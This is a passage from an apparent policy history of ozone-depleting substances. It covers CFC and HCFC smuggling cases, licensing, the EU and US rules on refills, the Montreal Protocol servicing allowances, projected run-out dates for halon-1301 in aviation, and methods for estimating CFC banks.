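- Allied Refrigeration, an American company, agreed to a $1 million fine and five years' probation, according to ACHR News' *U.S. Firm Pleads in 'Freon' Smuggling Case*. Prosecutors had charged it with receiving about 18,000 cylinders of Indian-made CFCs, or some 245 tonnes.
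- In EPA's *Texas Man Sentenced for Smuggling CFCs* (1997), the gas amounted to 60 pounds, which a man had tried to carry from Mexico on a Greyhound bus. A judge gave him a $1,000 fine and six months in prison, which he could avoid by completing a year's probation.

Federal agencies seized 1.5 million pounds of CFCs, about 680 tonnes, between 1994 and January 1997. Officials thought smugglers had brought in at least 20 million pounds in 1996 alone. Even if every seizure had happened in 1996, the agencies would have caught less than 8 per cent of that amount. The Florida paperwork case involved nearly 8 million pounds, five times as much as all the seizures combined.

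The figure of 20 million pounds a year is uncertain. Boroshok cites the same number from a July 1995 trade journal, with a loss of about $100 million a year in taxes, so officials in 1997 may have been repeating an old estimate. A joint estimate by industry and government in 1995 was twice as high, at 40 million pounds a year. EIA's *Tracing suspicious shipments of ozone-depleting Substances* puts worldwide smuggling in the late 1990s at 40,000 tonnes a year, or 20 per cent of all trade in CFCs, though EIA was campaigning for stricter enforcement. The seizures and convictions show that the trade was large, but nobody measured any of these quantities directly.

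Europe also had an illegal trade, which EIA's *Chilling Facts About A Burning Issue* (1997) called "large-scale, widespread and unchecked". No case reached an EU court until 2001, when the director of a company called Taifun received a two-year suspended sentence and a fine equivalent to €230,000. The case showed that China had replaced Russia as the main source of contraband. Smugglers declared new CFCs as recycled, as they had in America, or labelled them as HCFC-22, which was still legal.

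### Import and export licences

The treaty had no check on individual shipments until September 1997, when the parties agreed in Montreal to an amendment requiring them to license imports and exports. The licensing requirement covers new, used, recycled and reclaimed substances, so labelling a shipment as recycled no longer exempts it from inspection. The amendment bound only governments that ratified it, and the first deadline for setting up a licensing system was 1 January 2000.

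Under the EU's licensing system, an importer applying for a licence must name the exporter, the country of export and, for some shipments, the country where the gas will end up. Licensing exports as well was meant to let governments compare records. If a shipment leaves one country as CFC-12 and arrives in another as something else, their records should not match.

Licences don't stop people from mislabelling tanks. *A Brief History of Illegal Trade in ODSs and HFCs*, by the European fluorocarbon industry's technical committee (EFCTC), describes a tank that customs officers examined. Large stickers declared it to be HFC-32, a legal refrigerant, but the tank was not of a class approved for HFC-32, and its temperature and pressure were wrong for that gas. A sample turned out to be HCFC-22. The officer who spotted the problem had taken UNEP's training on illegal trade, and EFCTC credits both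 the licences and the treaty's effort to train customs staff.

It is hard to say how much the licences achieved. EIA's *Unfinished Business* (2001) complained that illegal trade was still undermining the treaty, but many countries had barely started licensing by then. Even when customs officers seize refrigerant, it can sit in their stores for years in poor conditions, where it may leak, as Mercado and Brack (2026) point out in *Evaluating Options for Sustainably Financed Action on ODS and HFC Banks*.

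### Europe: a last date for refilling

The EU's 1994 law had ended most CFC production but allowed owners to keep refilling their machines. *Regulation (EC) No 2037/2000 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2000) stopped this by banning the use of CFCs. It defined "use" to include refilling equipment, and "controlled substances" to include recovered, recycled and reclaimed material, so the ban covered refills with old gas as well as new.

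The regulation allowed companies other than producers to sell CFCs for servicing until 31 December 1999, and technicians to use them until 31 December 2000. The first date had passed before the regulation took effect on 1 October 2000, so the trade magazine Building told its readers that all supply of CFCs, even free of charge, would be illegal from that day. Technicians then had three months to use up the CFCs they already had.

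The regulation set no date for switching off CFC cooling equipment. An owner could run a working machine indefinitely, and even sell it, provided it was made before the law took effect. According to the British guidance in NetRegs' *Stationary refrigeration, air conditioning and heat pumps*, the owner had to convert or replace the machine once it had lost too much gas to work. The Commission could also exempt existing military equipment until the end of 2008. Halon fire systems, by contrast, had to be removed by a deadline.

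According to the European Parliament, its final negotiations with the member states were mainly about how quickly to stop servicing equipment with HCFCs. The compromise banned servicing with virgin HCFCs from 1 January 2010 and with recycled ones from 1 January 2015. It also required the Commission to review the alternatives by the end of 2008, with a view to avoiding "undue abandonment of equipment", and to consider changing the 2015 date, which was ultimately kept.

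The EU also made it compulsory to recover HCFCs from cooling systems starting on 1 October 2000, and from household appliances starting at the end of 2001, according to *European Regulation 2037/2000*, a guide by the refrigerant supplier Climalife. Owners of fixed equipment holding more than 3 kilograms of refrigerant had to have it checked for leaks every year. The American leak rules applied only to equipment holding at least 50 pounds (about 23 kilograms), and required repairs above the leak threshold but no routine checks.

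From 2010 to 2014, recycled HCFCs were legal in Europe and new ones were not, which again created an incentive to label new gas as recycled. The European Union noted this risk in the preamble to its replacement law, Regulation 1005/2009. Under the regulation, a company could use recycled HCFCs only if it had recovered them itself or had someone recover them on its behalf. This rule made it much harder to buy supposedly recycled gas from a stranger. Reclaimed HCFCs could be sold only in containers labelled with the batch number and the name and address of the reclamation plant.

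### What the two routes did to scrapping, cost and leaks

| Gas used for the refill | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| New CFCs from old stocks | No end date | Until 31 December 2000 |
| Recycled or reclaimed CFCs | No end date | Until 31 December 2000 |
| New HCFC-22 | Production and imports ended on 1 January 2020; old stocks have no end date | Until 31 December 2009 |
| Recycled or reclaimed HCFC-22 | No end date | Until 31 December 2014 |

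In theory, the European rules should have retired CFC equipment sooner than the American ones, because after 2000 owners could not lawfully recharge a leaking machine with CFCs at any price. American owners could decide for themselves, and the figures for 1995 show that most chose to wait. But those figures end just as production stopped, before buyers faced the highest prices, and a comparable European count of machines scrapped or converted because of the ban is hard to find. The American figures also don't separate the effect of the rules from the ordinary replacement of worn-out chillers.

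American owners paid for the shortage gradually, a few pounds of refrigerant at a time. European owners faced a single large bill when a machine lost its refrigerant, though they had years of warning. The 2000 regulation called on member states to consider helping small businesses with the switch. I know of no estimate of the total cost to owners under either regime that would allow a fair comparison.

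Leakage is the hardest to judge. Suppose a cooling plant holds 100 kilograms of CFC-12 and leaks 10 kilograms a year, which is within the American threshold for mandatory leak repair. With annual refills, it releases 100 kilograms over ten years and still holds 100 kilograms at the end. A refill ban would force the owner to repair, convert or retire the plant before then, so this plant would release less.

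A refill ban reduces emissions in the long run only if someone collects and destroys the recycled gas that would have gone into the refills. In the United States, a technician who recovered CFC-12 could sell it untaxed in a market where the price was tens of dollars a pound. In Europe after 2000, the gas had no lawful use in servicing, so technicians earned nothing by collecting it, and the legal duty to recover it was the only deterrent to venting. The American system rewarded collection more reliably, but much of the collected gas went back into machines that leaked.

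High prices were also supposed to make American owners repair leaks. Cheaper smuggled gas weakened that incentive for anyone who bought it, and the EPA could not check every garage. Any claim that equipment leaked less under one system than the other is a guess without measured leak rates for comparable machines in the United States and Europe.

### The treaty's own allowance for servicing HCFCs

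The treaty reserved no new CFCs for servicing old equipment. After the deadline, a government could ask for an essential-use exemption, but keeping an old air conditioner running didn't qualify. The parties did include a servicing allowance for HCFCs, which goes back to the 1992 bargain over existing equipment that Reinstein described. They kept one when they brought the HCFC phase-out forward in 2007.

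| | Developed countries | Article 5 parties |
|---|---|---|
| Consumption otherwise ends | 1 January 2020 | 1 January 2030 |
| Servicing allowance | Up to 0.5% of the baseline in each year | 2.5% of the baseline a year, on average |
| Allowance runs | 2020 to 2029 | 2030 to 2039 |
| Equipment that qualifies | In existence on 1 January 2020 | In existence on 1 January 2030 |

The baseline is each country's reference level of HCFC consumption, in tonnes weighted by ozone depletion potential. For Article 5 parties it is the average for 2009 and 2010. A developed country with a baseline of 1,000 weighted tonnes can consume up to 5 weighted tonnes a year, or 50 over the decade, and can't carry any unused amount into the next year. The treaty gives HCFC-22 an ozone depletion potential of 0.055, so 5 weighted tonnes is about 91 actual tonnes of that gas.

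An Article 5 party with the same baseline gets 250 weighted tonnes for the decade, five times as much, and can divide them among the years as it likes. It could consume 100 in 2030 and almost nothing by 2039. This flexibility suits a bank of old machines, which needs the most refilling at the start.

In 2018 the parties extended the developed countries' allowance to a few other small uses, including fire protection equipment that existed on 1 January 2020. The allowance covers only newly made or imported virgin gas. Under the 1992 rule, recycled HCFCs do not count as consumption, so a country can use as much as it can recover.

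National rules were often stricter than the treaty. The EU banned virgin HCFCs from servicing ten years before the treaty's allowance for developed countries began. From 2010, the United States allowed new HCFC-22 only for servicing equipment made before that year, and it ended production and imports in 2020.

Smuggling resumed as the American supply of HCFC-22 tightened. The U.S. Department of Justice says that one importer and a partner brought in about 309,500 kilograms from China between June and August 2007 without the required allowances. Prosecutors indicted the importer in 2012, and police arrested him in Miami ten years later. ACHR News' *Company Executive Pleads Guilty to Illegal Purchase and Sale of Smuggled R-22* (2012) reports that an executive bought about 55,500 kilograms from importers without allowances and that his company distributed it across the United States. By then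 the federal investigation, Operation Catch-22, had produced nearly a dozen convictions.

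## 1994–2026: Halon fire systems supplied from a shrinking stock

Developed countries stopped making halons at the end of 1993, two years before they stopped making CFCs. From then on, anyone who needed to refill a halon fire system had to find halon that someone else was giving up. Owners of HCFC air conditioners, by contrast, got a ten-year allowance of new gas for refills.

The stock met the need for about three decades, but it is now running down. Civil aviation, which still installs halon in every new airliner, has the most to lose.

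### Why halon production could stop first

The 1987 treaty only froze halon production at its 1986 level, starting in 1992. In London in 1990 the parties agreed to end production by 2000, and in Copenhagen in 1992 they brought the deadline forward to 1 January 1994.

They could move so fast partly because fire systems, unlike cooling plants, lose little gas in normal use. Many owners also had no real need for halon, since a computer room can have sprinklers or a system that floods it with nitrogen or argon. When an owner switched, the old cylinders could go to a user with no substitute, such as an airline. The stock was therefore large compared with what those users would need for many years.

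The parties wrote this reasoning into the rules for exemptions. Decision IV/25, which they also adopted in Copenhagen, treats a use as essential only if it meets two conditions:

- It is necessary for health or safety, or critical for the functioning of society.
- No alternative is technically and economically feasible and also acceptable for health and the environment.

Even for an essential use, the parties can permit new production only if two further conditions hold:

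- Users have taken all economically feasible steps to minimise the use and its emissions.
- Existing stocks of banked or recycled material can't supply enough of the substance at the required quality.

For halon, the condition about stocks matters most. A government can't get permission to make new halon for aircraft while halon from old computer rooms can meet the need.

The parties first applied the test to halon in 1993. They concluded that developed countries needed no production for 1994, because most uses had alternatives and the existing stock was sufficient in quantity and quality. According to EPA's *Halons Program*, recycled halon has been the only supply in the United States since 1 January 1994. It comes from stockpiles and retired systems in the country and abroad.

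Global production ended in 2010, according to Jensen Hughes, a fire-safety consultancy.

### Clearing houses and removal orders

An airline that needs 50 kilograms of halon has no easy way of finding the bank or telephone company that is about to scrap some. In 1992 the parties asked UNEP to run an international clearing house, an office that passes on information about who has halon and who wants it. Several countries set up their own. Australia opened a National Halon Bank, a physical store that took in surplus halon and supplied users who still needed it. The American and British bodies, the Halon Recycling Corporation and the Halon Users National Consortium, mainly put sellers in touch with buyers. (A "halon bank" in this sense is an organisation or a warehouse, not the total quantity in existence.)

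The trade could cross borders without using up anybody's allowance, because used substances no longer counted as consumption.

In 1998 the parties adopted Decision X/7, in which they asked every government for a national or regional strategy for managing its halons. Developed countries were to submit theirs by the end of July 2000. Governments were to consider discouraging halon in new installations, encouraging substitutes, and arranging safe recovery, storage and destruction. They were also to consider a target date for removing all non-critical systems, after assessing whether critical users would have enough halon, but the decision did not require any removals.

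The European Union's Regulation 2037/2000, which also ended CFC refills, required owners to decommission halon fire systems and extinguishers by the end of 2003 and to have the gas recovered. It allowed refills of existing systems with recycled halon only until the end of 2002. The regulation exempted a list of critical uses, including aircraft engines and cargo holds, military vehicles and warships, some oil, gas and petrochemical plants, and parts of nuclear facilities.

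Halon systems can stay full for decades if nobody sets them off, so a refill ban like the one for CFC chillers would have left most of them in place. That is probably why the EU set a removal date for fire systems but not for chillers, though the regulation does not give the reason.

The order also made available halon that would otherwise have stayed in installed equipment. This helped critical users only when owners sold the gas instead of paying to have it destroyed. The EU has since set end dates for the critical uses too, including the end of 2040 for cargo holds.

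### Why the usable part runs out first

TEAP's committee on fire suppression divides the halon-1301 bank into two parts. The *unavailable* bank is the halon in what the committee calls enduring uses, such as aircraft, military equipment, nuclear plants and oil and gas facilities. The *available* bank is halon that could be supplied to those users, mostly from computer rooms and similar places where the owner can do without it.

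When a system in an enduring use leaks or goes off, its owner refills it from the available bank. Each kilogram that escapes from an aircraft therefore comes out of somebody else's old computer room, and the quantity in aircraft stays about the same. In symbols, if *A* is the available bank, *U* the unavailable bank and *r* the share that escapes each year from both,

$$A_t = (1-r)\,A_{t-1} - r\,U$$

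Suppose *U* is 24,000 tonnes, *A* is 6,000 tonnes and 2 per cent escapes each year. In the first year the available bank loses 120 tonnes to escape and 480 tonnes to refills, which leaves 5,400. After eleven years only 22 tonnes are left. The world still has about 24,000 tonnes of halon, 80 per cent of what it started with, but almost every refill has to take gas from another system that needs it.

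The committee calls this the run-out date. Systems that are full on that date would keep working, but if a false alarm in a cargo hold emptied a bottle, the airline couldn't refill it. Manufacturers would also have no halon for new aircraft.

In 2014, 2017 and 2018, the parties asked for estimates of when halon stocks would run out. The 2018 request singled out civil aviation (IISD, 2018). UNEP's *Report of the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel* (2026) lists the resulting estimates and adds a new one.

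| Year of analysis | Total halon-1301 bank (tonnes) | Available bank (tonnes) | Run-out range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 42,000 | 15,500 | 2036–2056 |
| 2018 | 37,750 | 12,500 | 2032–2054 |
| 2022 | 34,310 | 7,620 | 2030–2049 |
| 2026 | About 31,000 | 4,170–8,592, depending on the scenario | 2031–2039 |

Between 2015 and 2022 the available bank fell by 7,880 tonnes while the unavailable bank grew slightly, from 26,500 to 26,690 tonnes, so the total fell by 7,690 tonnes. Some of this could be the committee reclassifying halon as its information improved, but the refilling argument predicts this pattern.

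The projected run-out dates have also moved earlier. The middle of the range was 31 years away in 2015, about 25 in 2018, 17 or 18 in 2022 and 9 in 2026, so the projected supply shrank by 22 years in 11 years. The committee attributes the shift to faster depletion of the available bank. This can't be the whole explanation, because a projection that fully allowed for refills would already have included the depletion. The earlier estimates must also have been too optimistic about how much halon its owners would give up or how slowly the enduring uses would lose it. In 2026 the early end of the range moved later for the first time, from 2030 to 2031, while the late end moved ten years earlier.

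### Japan's half

The committee's breakdown of the bank by holder shows who has the halon.

| Holder | 2022 estimate (tonnes) | 2026 estimate (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|
| Japan | 16,455 | 16,359 |
| Computer facilities and similar | 7,331 | 4,170–8,592 |
| Aircraft in service | 4,001 | 1,574–3,112 |
| Armed forces, in equipment | 2,250 | 2,250–3,300 |
| Armed forces, in reserve | 1,992 | 992–2,616 |
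| Oil and gas, including reserves | 1,500 | 1,851 |
| Nuclear, including reserves | 492 | 500 |
| Ships | 199 | 83 |
| Aviation's own reserve | 90 | 90 |

Japan has 52 per cent of the world total. The 7,620 tonnes that the committee called available in 2022 equals the halon in computer facilities, on ships and in aviation's small reserve, so the Japanese halon counts as unavailable.

On these figures, Japan's stock shrank by 96 tonnes between the two estimates, or about 0.15 per cent a year. The rest of the world's fell from 17,855 to about 15,300 tonnes, or nearly 4 per cent a year. The Japanese figure is an inventory, which can miss undetected leaks. But if it is even roughly right, halon can stay in a well-kept fire system almost indefinitely, and the losses elsewhere are largely due to maintenance and handling.

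Japan's halon would make a big difference to aviation. A tenth of it is about 1,640 tonnes, roughly a quarter of the available bank in the committee's middle scenarios. Japan would have to replace working fire systems to release it, and the treaty gives other countries no claim on it. If the parties had turned the 1998 request for strategies into a duty to remove halon, like the European one, much of this gas might have reached the market years ago, although owners would probably have destroyed or lost some of it.

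### How the committee reached 2035

The 2026 estimate starts from the 2022 breakdown, which the committee's specialists corrected sector by sector. They then estimated how fast each sector loses halon, working backwards from the total because nobody measures the rate directly for most sectors.

The committee has a separate, older model of the bank and its emissions, and its results agree well with emissions that scientists infer from measurements of the air, most recently for 2024. For the new estimate, the committee took that model's average emissions for 2015 to 2024 and looked for sector loss rates that would add up to the same total. It did this in two ways:

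- It fixed the loss rates of every sector except aviation, then adjusted aviation's rate until the total matched.
- It fixed the rates for aviation, oil and gas, and reserves, then adjusted the rate for other installed systems until the total matched.

With the rates settled, the model runs the bank forward until the available part is gone. A later date allows for the reserves that the armed forces and others hold, if they release them to keep enduring uses supplied. The committee ran 20 scenarios, in which it varied the loss rates, the quantity in aircraft, the size of the available bank and the size of the reserves. Five of them show the spread:

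| Scenario | Available bank (tonnes) | Loss rate needed to match the total | Available bank runs out | With reserves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average quantity in aircraft | 6,413 | Aviation, 12.1% a year | 2035 | 2036 |
| High quantity in aircraft, 10% less available | 4,170 | Aviation, 12.5% | 2031 | 2034 |
| Low quantity in aircraft, 5% more available | 8,592 | Aviation, 14.4% | 2039 | 2039 |
| Aviation fixed at 10% | 5,801 | Other installed systems, 3.55% | 2034 | 2036 |
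| Aviation fixed at 8%, smaller reserves | 7,365 | Other installed systems, 4.04% | 2037 | 2042 |

The 20 scenarios gave dates from 2030 to 2042. The committee dropped those it found implausible, such as one that needed aircraft to lose 19.2 per cent of their halon a year, or those where other installed systems lost 4 per cent or more. That left 2031 to 2039, which it reports as 2035 plus or minus four years. As a further check, it identified the two scenarios that best reproduced emissions year by year and not just on average, which gave 2034 and 2037.

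The four-year range is the spread of the scenarios that the committee's experts considered plausible, not a statistical margin of error. The scenario in which the stock lasted until 2042 was excluded because its loss rate, 4.04 per cent, was just above the cutoff.

The aviation rate is also the least reliable number in the exercise. It is whatever remains after the other sectors have been given plausible rates, so any mistake about computer rooms or warships carries over into it. The rate depends too on how much halon is in aircraft. The 2022 assessment put that at 4,001 tonnes, but the aircraft manufacturers' trade body has now calculated an average of 2,476 tonnes from fleet data and typical bottle sizes. If the smaller figure is right, the same emissions mean a higher loss rate.

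Taken at face value, these figures imply that about 300 tonnes a year, or 12.1 per cent of 2,476 tonnes, escape from aircraft and the workshops that service them. Few of these losses would involve a real fire. The trade body lists false fire alarms, leaks and contamination during maintenance as causes.

The committee is looking for independent evidence. It has compared the locations of 27 major aircraft maintenance sites in Europe, out of 123 on its list, with a map of halon-1301 emissions in 2021 and 2022 that scientists derived from air measurements. Some of the sites lie at or near emission hot spots and others don't, so the comparison has so far neither confirmed nor ruled out a large aviation leak.

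### Halon that never arrived from the shipyards

Reported supplies of halon from old ships are far below expectations. Many ships had halon systems in their engine rooms, and South Asian shipbreaking yards could recover the gas. In 2015 the consultancy ICF estimated that shipbreaking could provide 200 to 300 tonnes a year. Bangladesh and India have reported 22 tonnes for the last three years combined, or about 7 tonnes a year.

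The committee has confirmed that in many cases the cylinders were gone before the ship reached the breakers, and UNEP gives three possible reasons. Shipowners take them off to use as spares on ships still in service, because halon-1301 has become valuable. Thieves steal them while the ship is laid up or on its last voyage. Some European and American ports require owners to remove ozone-depleting substances before a ship leaves for the breakers.

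Aviation can no longer get this halon through any channel that the committee can count on, though the halon may not have escaped. A cylinder that an owner keeps as a spare is still useful, and a stolen one probably ends up with a buyer who needs it. There is also little left to come. The committee estimates that ships hold 83 tonnes in total, less than half of one year's supply on the 2015 estimate.

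ICF's estimate counted the halon on old ships as available future supply, but shipowners turned out to have plans for it. The same could happen with the halon in computer rooms. As the price rises, owners have more reason to sell but also more reason to hoard, and the run-out model can't predict which effect will be stronger.

### Aircraft

Crews can't reach a fire in an airliner's cargo hold during flight. The halon system floods the hold to suppress the fire, then slowly releases more gas to keep it from flaring up again before the aircraft lands. Halon-1301 also protects the engines. The committee reported in 2026 that the position on alternatives hadn't changed and that cargo holds and engines still depended on halon-1301.

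The trade body estimates that manufacturers will deliver about 3,400 aircraft a year over the next 20 years, and that these will need about 175 tonnes of halon-1301 a year (range 119 to 220). Airlines can recover some of this halon from aircraft they retire. Halon installed in a new aircraft moves from the available bank to the unavailable one, even though it hasn't escaped, and the aircraft then adds to the demand for refills.

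According to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–17 July 2026* (2026), the committee told delegates that aircraft designs now in production will rely on halon-1301 for at least 50 years. An airliner built in 2034 could still need refills in the 2080s, about half a century after supplies are expected to run out and long after the EU's 2040 end date for halon in cargo holds.

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency that sets standards for air travel, tried to stop this at the design stage. Its earlier resolutions called for replacing halon in the cargo holds of any aircraft type whose maker applies for certification after a date in 2024. Manufacturers can still build existing types with halon for as long as airlines buy them, and types stay in production for decades. This is looser than the treaty's treatment of CFC refrigerators, because it also allows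 new copies of old designs.

Manufacturers now say they can't meet the rule even for new types. The leading candidate to replace halon in cargo holds is a blend of carbon dioxide and 2-BTP, a chemical that already works in hand-held extinguishers. The EPA has listed the blend as acceptable for cargo holds and engines, with conditions, although the American delegation still described approval as pending in July 2026.

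The larger obstacle is another environmental measure, the EU's proposed restriction on PFAS, a family of long-lasting fluorinated chemicals that includes 2-BTP under the broader definitions. In March 2026 a committee of the European Chemicals Agency issued a draft opinion recommending a 12-year exemption for 2-BTP in hand-held extinguishers on aircraft and none for the blend in cargo holds. The industry says it won't commit to 2-BTP unless it is confident it can use the chemical for the next 12 to 25 years. The EU's delegates replied that they had approved 2-BTP, were ready to approve "anything" the airlines submitted, and might exempt critical sectors from the PFAS rules.

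### Resolution A42-11 and decision XXXVII/4

In September 2025 the aircraft manufacturers, the pilots' federation and the business aviation association took the problem to ICAO's Assembly in Montreal. In a supporting paper, the manufacturers asked for a new deadline for replacing halon in cargo holds. They also said that, without an acceptable alternative, it was crucial to explore an essential-use nomination, which would mean making halon again.

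The Assembly adopted Resolution A42-11, which did some of what they wanted. It directs ICAO's Council to propose a revised and "sustainable" cut-off date for new aircraft types, based on data about halon supplies, progress on alternatives and safety. It also encourages governments to work with the treaty's bodies on assessing the reserves and managing the banks, "including an essential use nomination" for cargo holds. The same resolution repeats the old instruction to mandate replacement from around 2024, which seems inconsistent with asking for a revised date. The Council has not yet set a new one.

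Two months later the parties to the Montreal Protocol met in Nairobi and adopted decision XXXVII/4 (Earth Negotiations Bulletin, 2025). The decision describes the long-term supply of halon-1301 as uncertain because key sectors continue to use it, used halon is difficult to ship across borders, people are destroying it to earn carbon credits, and users of halon-2402 are switching to halon-1301.

The parties asked for information and cooperation rather than new controls. They asked the Ozone Secretariat to work with ICAO so that TEAP could assess aviation's needs and report on where the halon is. They encouraged each other to reconsider import and export restrictions that delay trade in used halon, while respecting the Basel Convention, the treaty on hazardous waste shipments. They also invited information on alternatives by 31 March 2026. The Secretariat received 35 submissions, which TEAP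 will consider in its 2027 report.

### Would new production qualify?

Nobody has yet nominated halon-1301 for aircraft, and the four conditions of 1992 suggest how hard it would be.

Aviation would most easily meet the safety condition. The condition on alternatives also appears to be met for cargo holds, at least until regulators certify the blend, but not for hand-held extinguishers. If the committee's loss rates are roughly right, aviation loses a tenth of its halon each year, mostly without a fire. It would therefore struggle more to show that it has taken every feasible step to reduce emissions, since reducing those losses is an obvious remaining step. The committee noted that lower aviation losses would delay the run-out date and give more time to bring in an alternative for cargo holds.

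The main dispute is over the condition on stocks. About 31,000 tonnes of halon-1301 still exist. Decision IV/25 refers to existing stocks of banked or recycled material, and the committee only later distinguished available from unavailable halon. An opponent of a nomination could point to the halon in Japan. A supporter would answer that halon in a working fire system in Tokyo is effectively unobtainable, and that no government would strip its own buildings to supply foreign airlines.

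A nomination for new production fails on a plain reading of the rule while the available bank still has several thousand tonnes. But if governments wait until the bank is empty, airlines may have to ground aircraft until new supply is arranged. Factories could probably provide it fairly quickly, because some already make halon-1301 as a feedstock for other chemicals, which the treaty doesn't count as production. The parties would still have to approve production for fire systems, though, and they meet once a year.

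Under this procedure, a government nominates a quantity for its own production or consumption in a given year. But an airliner may belong to an airline in one country, fly to forty others and have its halon bottles refilled in whichever one has the workshop. UNEP's report concludes that no individual party will be able to work out its annual aviation needs, and suggests that the parties consider whether to change the process.

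Supplying only the new aircraft would take about 175 tonnes of halon-1301 a year. That is a small tonnage, but the treaty assigns halon-1301 an ozone depletion potential of 10, so it could deplete as much ozone as 1,750 tonnes of CFC-11. Most of it would stay in the aircraft at first and escape over the following years, at a rate that depends on the airlines.

Governments discussed halon supply at the Open-ended Working Group in Bangkok in July 2026. According to Earth Negotiations Bulletin, India wanted the committee to review and simplify the essential-use process to make it responsive to developing countries. Australia and Canada worried about how the run-out date could affect the phase-out of ozone-depleting substances in general. Australia said that nobody should destroy halon that can still be reclaimed, and the United States also criticised destruction for short-term financial gain.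 The committee said that halon need not be completely pure to be reprocessed to specification, so a contaminated batch can be saved with enough time and money. Saudi Arabia wanted closer work with ICAO and more use of recycled halon. The Bulletin does not record any delegation asking for production to restart. The parties closed the item on the understanding that they could take it up again in 2027.

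### The Kigali meeting of November 2026

The parties met next in Kigali from 2 to 6 November 2026, and halon wasn't on the provisional agenda. UNEP's *Issues for discussion by and information for the attention of the Thirty-Eighth Meeting* (2026) mentions halon only in following up on earlier decisions, mainly through a practical guide to shipping controlled substances across borders, which the Secretariat planned to finish in time for the meeting.

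UNEP's *Draft decisions for consideration by the Thirty-Eighth Meeting of the Parties* (2026) contains no proposal on managing halons or resuming their production. The only draft decision that concerns halons would add steam plasma arc to the list of approved technologies for destroying CFCs, HCFCs and HFCs. It leaves the technology's status for halons as "not determined" because the Canadian submission behind the draft included no supporting data for chemicals that contain bromine.

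A decision on halon supply could therefore only have come from a proposal that a party made during the week itself. The result reported from Kigali in allAfrica's *Rwanda* is $695 million for the Multilateral Fund for 2027 to 2029, of which $335 million is carried over from earlier years. Unless a party raised halon from the floor, the position has not changed since the Working Group met in July. Aviation has no permission for new halon, no government has asked for it, and the committee expects the available bank to run out in about nine years.

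## 2002–2009: Two ways of measuring banks give different answers

The halon committee checked its model of the bank against measurements of the air, and the two agreed well. When scientists made a similar comparison for CFCs in the early 2000s, the two methods gave very different bank sizes.

Banks were already clearly an important source of emissions. Governments reported that factories made 25 kilotonnes of CFC-11 and 55 of CFC-12 in 2003. Measurements of the air implied that 92 and 109 kilotonnes escaped that year, according to TEAP's *Task Force on Emissions Discrepancies Report* (2006). Even if everything made that year had escaped at once, nearly three-quarters of the CFC-11 emissions and half of the CFC-12 emissions must have come from elsewhere, most obviously from old equipment and foam.

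How long this would last depended on how much gas was left. A *top-down* estimate subtracts all the gas that has reached the air from all the gas ever made. A *bottom-up* estimate counts the equipment and works out how much gas is still inside. The treaty's scientific assessment published in 2003 used the top-down method and estimated that the banks were small. The IPCC and TEAP special report published in 2005 used the bottom-up method and estimated that they were much larger.

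### How far apart they were

*Chemical and Radiative Effects of Halocarbons and Their Replacement Compounds* (Velders, Madronich and colleagues, 2005), a chapter of the 2005 report, gave top-down estimates of the banks of 2.6 billion tonnes of CO2-equivalent for CFCs, 3.4 billion for HCFCs and 1.2 billion for HFCs. The same report included the IPCC's count of equipment, which put the CFC banks at about 16 billion tonnes, roughly six times the top-down figure.

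The following year a TEAP task force corrected the count and broke it down by substance. These are its figures for 2002, in kilotonnes:

| Substance | In cooling equipment | In insulating foam | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| CFC-11 | 93 | 1,975 | 2,067 |
| CFC-12 | 363 | 220 | 583 |
| HCFC-22 | 1,486 | 71 | 1,558 |
| HCFC-141b (mainly a foam-blowing agent) | not counted | 824 | 824 |
| HCFC-142b (mainly a foam-blowing agent) | not counted | 222 | 222 |

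The top-down figure of 2.6 billion tonnes of CO2-equivalent covers all CFCs. If all of it were CFC-11, it would amount to about 560 kilotonnes at the 2005 report's GWP of 4,680. So the top-down method implied a CFC-11 bank at most about a quarter as large as the one in the count, and smaller if any of the total was CFC-12.

The two methods agreed much more closely for HCFCs. The count of HCFC-22 comes to about 3 billion tonnes of CO2-equivalent at its 2022 GWP, and the top-down estimate for all HCFCs is 3.4 billion. The estimates were probably closer because HCFCs were newer, so a larger share of all HCFCs ever made was still in equipment and the subtraction was less sensitive to errors.

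### Top-down: subtract emissions from production

The top-down method needs no information about equipment. For CFC-11 it works like this:

1. Add up everything that factories have made since production began.
2. Measure the gas at stations far from any source, and scale the readings up to the whole atmosphere.
3. Work out each year's emissions, which equal the change in the amount in the air plus the amount that sunlight destroyed in the stratosphere.
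4. Subtract all emissions to date from all production to date.

If *G* is the amount of gas in the air and *τ* its lifetime in years, steps 3 and 4 are

$$\text{Emissions}_t = \Delta G_t + \frac{G_t}{\tau}$$

$$\text{Bank}_T = \sum_{t \le T} \left(\text{Prod}_t - \text{Emissions}_t\right)$$

CFC concentrations are well measured, and TEAP found that independent networks agreed on them to within 2 per cent. The lifetime is much less certain. Scientists infer it from models of the stratosphere or from samples taken there by aircraft and balloons. In 2003 their best estimate for CFC-11 was 45 years, with a range of 35 to 57.

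Suppose, using round numbers of about the right size, that the air holds 5,000 kilotonnes of CFC-11 and the amount is falling by 20 a year. If CFC-11 has a lifetime of 45 years, sunlight destroys 111 kilotonnes a year, so emissions must be 91 for the amount to fall by only 20. If the lifetime is 62.9 years, sunlight destroys only 79, and emissions are 59. The same measurements therefore give emissions estimates that differ by 32 kilotonnes a year, or nearly 1,000 kilotonnes over three decades.

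The subtraction in step 4 then magnifies any percentage error. If factories made 10,000 kilotonnes and 9,000 have escaped, the bank is 1,000. If they made 10,500, or 5 per cent more, the bank is 1,500, or 50 per cent more. The percentage error in production grows tenfold because production is ten times the size of the bank.

John Daniel and colleagues worked out what modest errors would do to the estimated banks for 2002, in a paper that TEAP summarised before its publication:

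| Change in the inputs | CFC-11 bank (kt) | CFC-12 bank (kt) |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime 10% longer | +250 | +190 |
| Surface air 1.10 times as rich in the gas as the average for the whole atmosphere, not the usual 1.07 | +140 | +200 |
| Past production 2% higher | +190 | +260 |

All three changes together would add about 580 kilotonnes of CFC-11 and 650 of CFC-12. The added CFC-12 is more than the whole counted bank of that gas, but the added CFC-11 closes well under half of its gap. Daniel and his colleagues thought that errors in the lifetime and in the scaling of surface readings could explain part of the disagreement but probably not all.

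Lickley and colleagues later repeated the top-down calculation for CFC-11 up to the 2010s. With a constant lifetime of 45 years, the calculated bank was empty by 2010, which cannot be right, since people were still scrapping refrigerators and buildings with CFC-11 in their foam. They then kept the same production figures but used lifetimes averaged from several stratospheric models, which shorten over time and average 62.9 years. This gave a bank of close to 1,000 kilotonnes in 2010.

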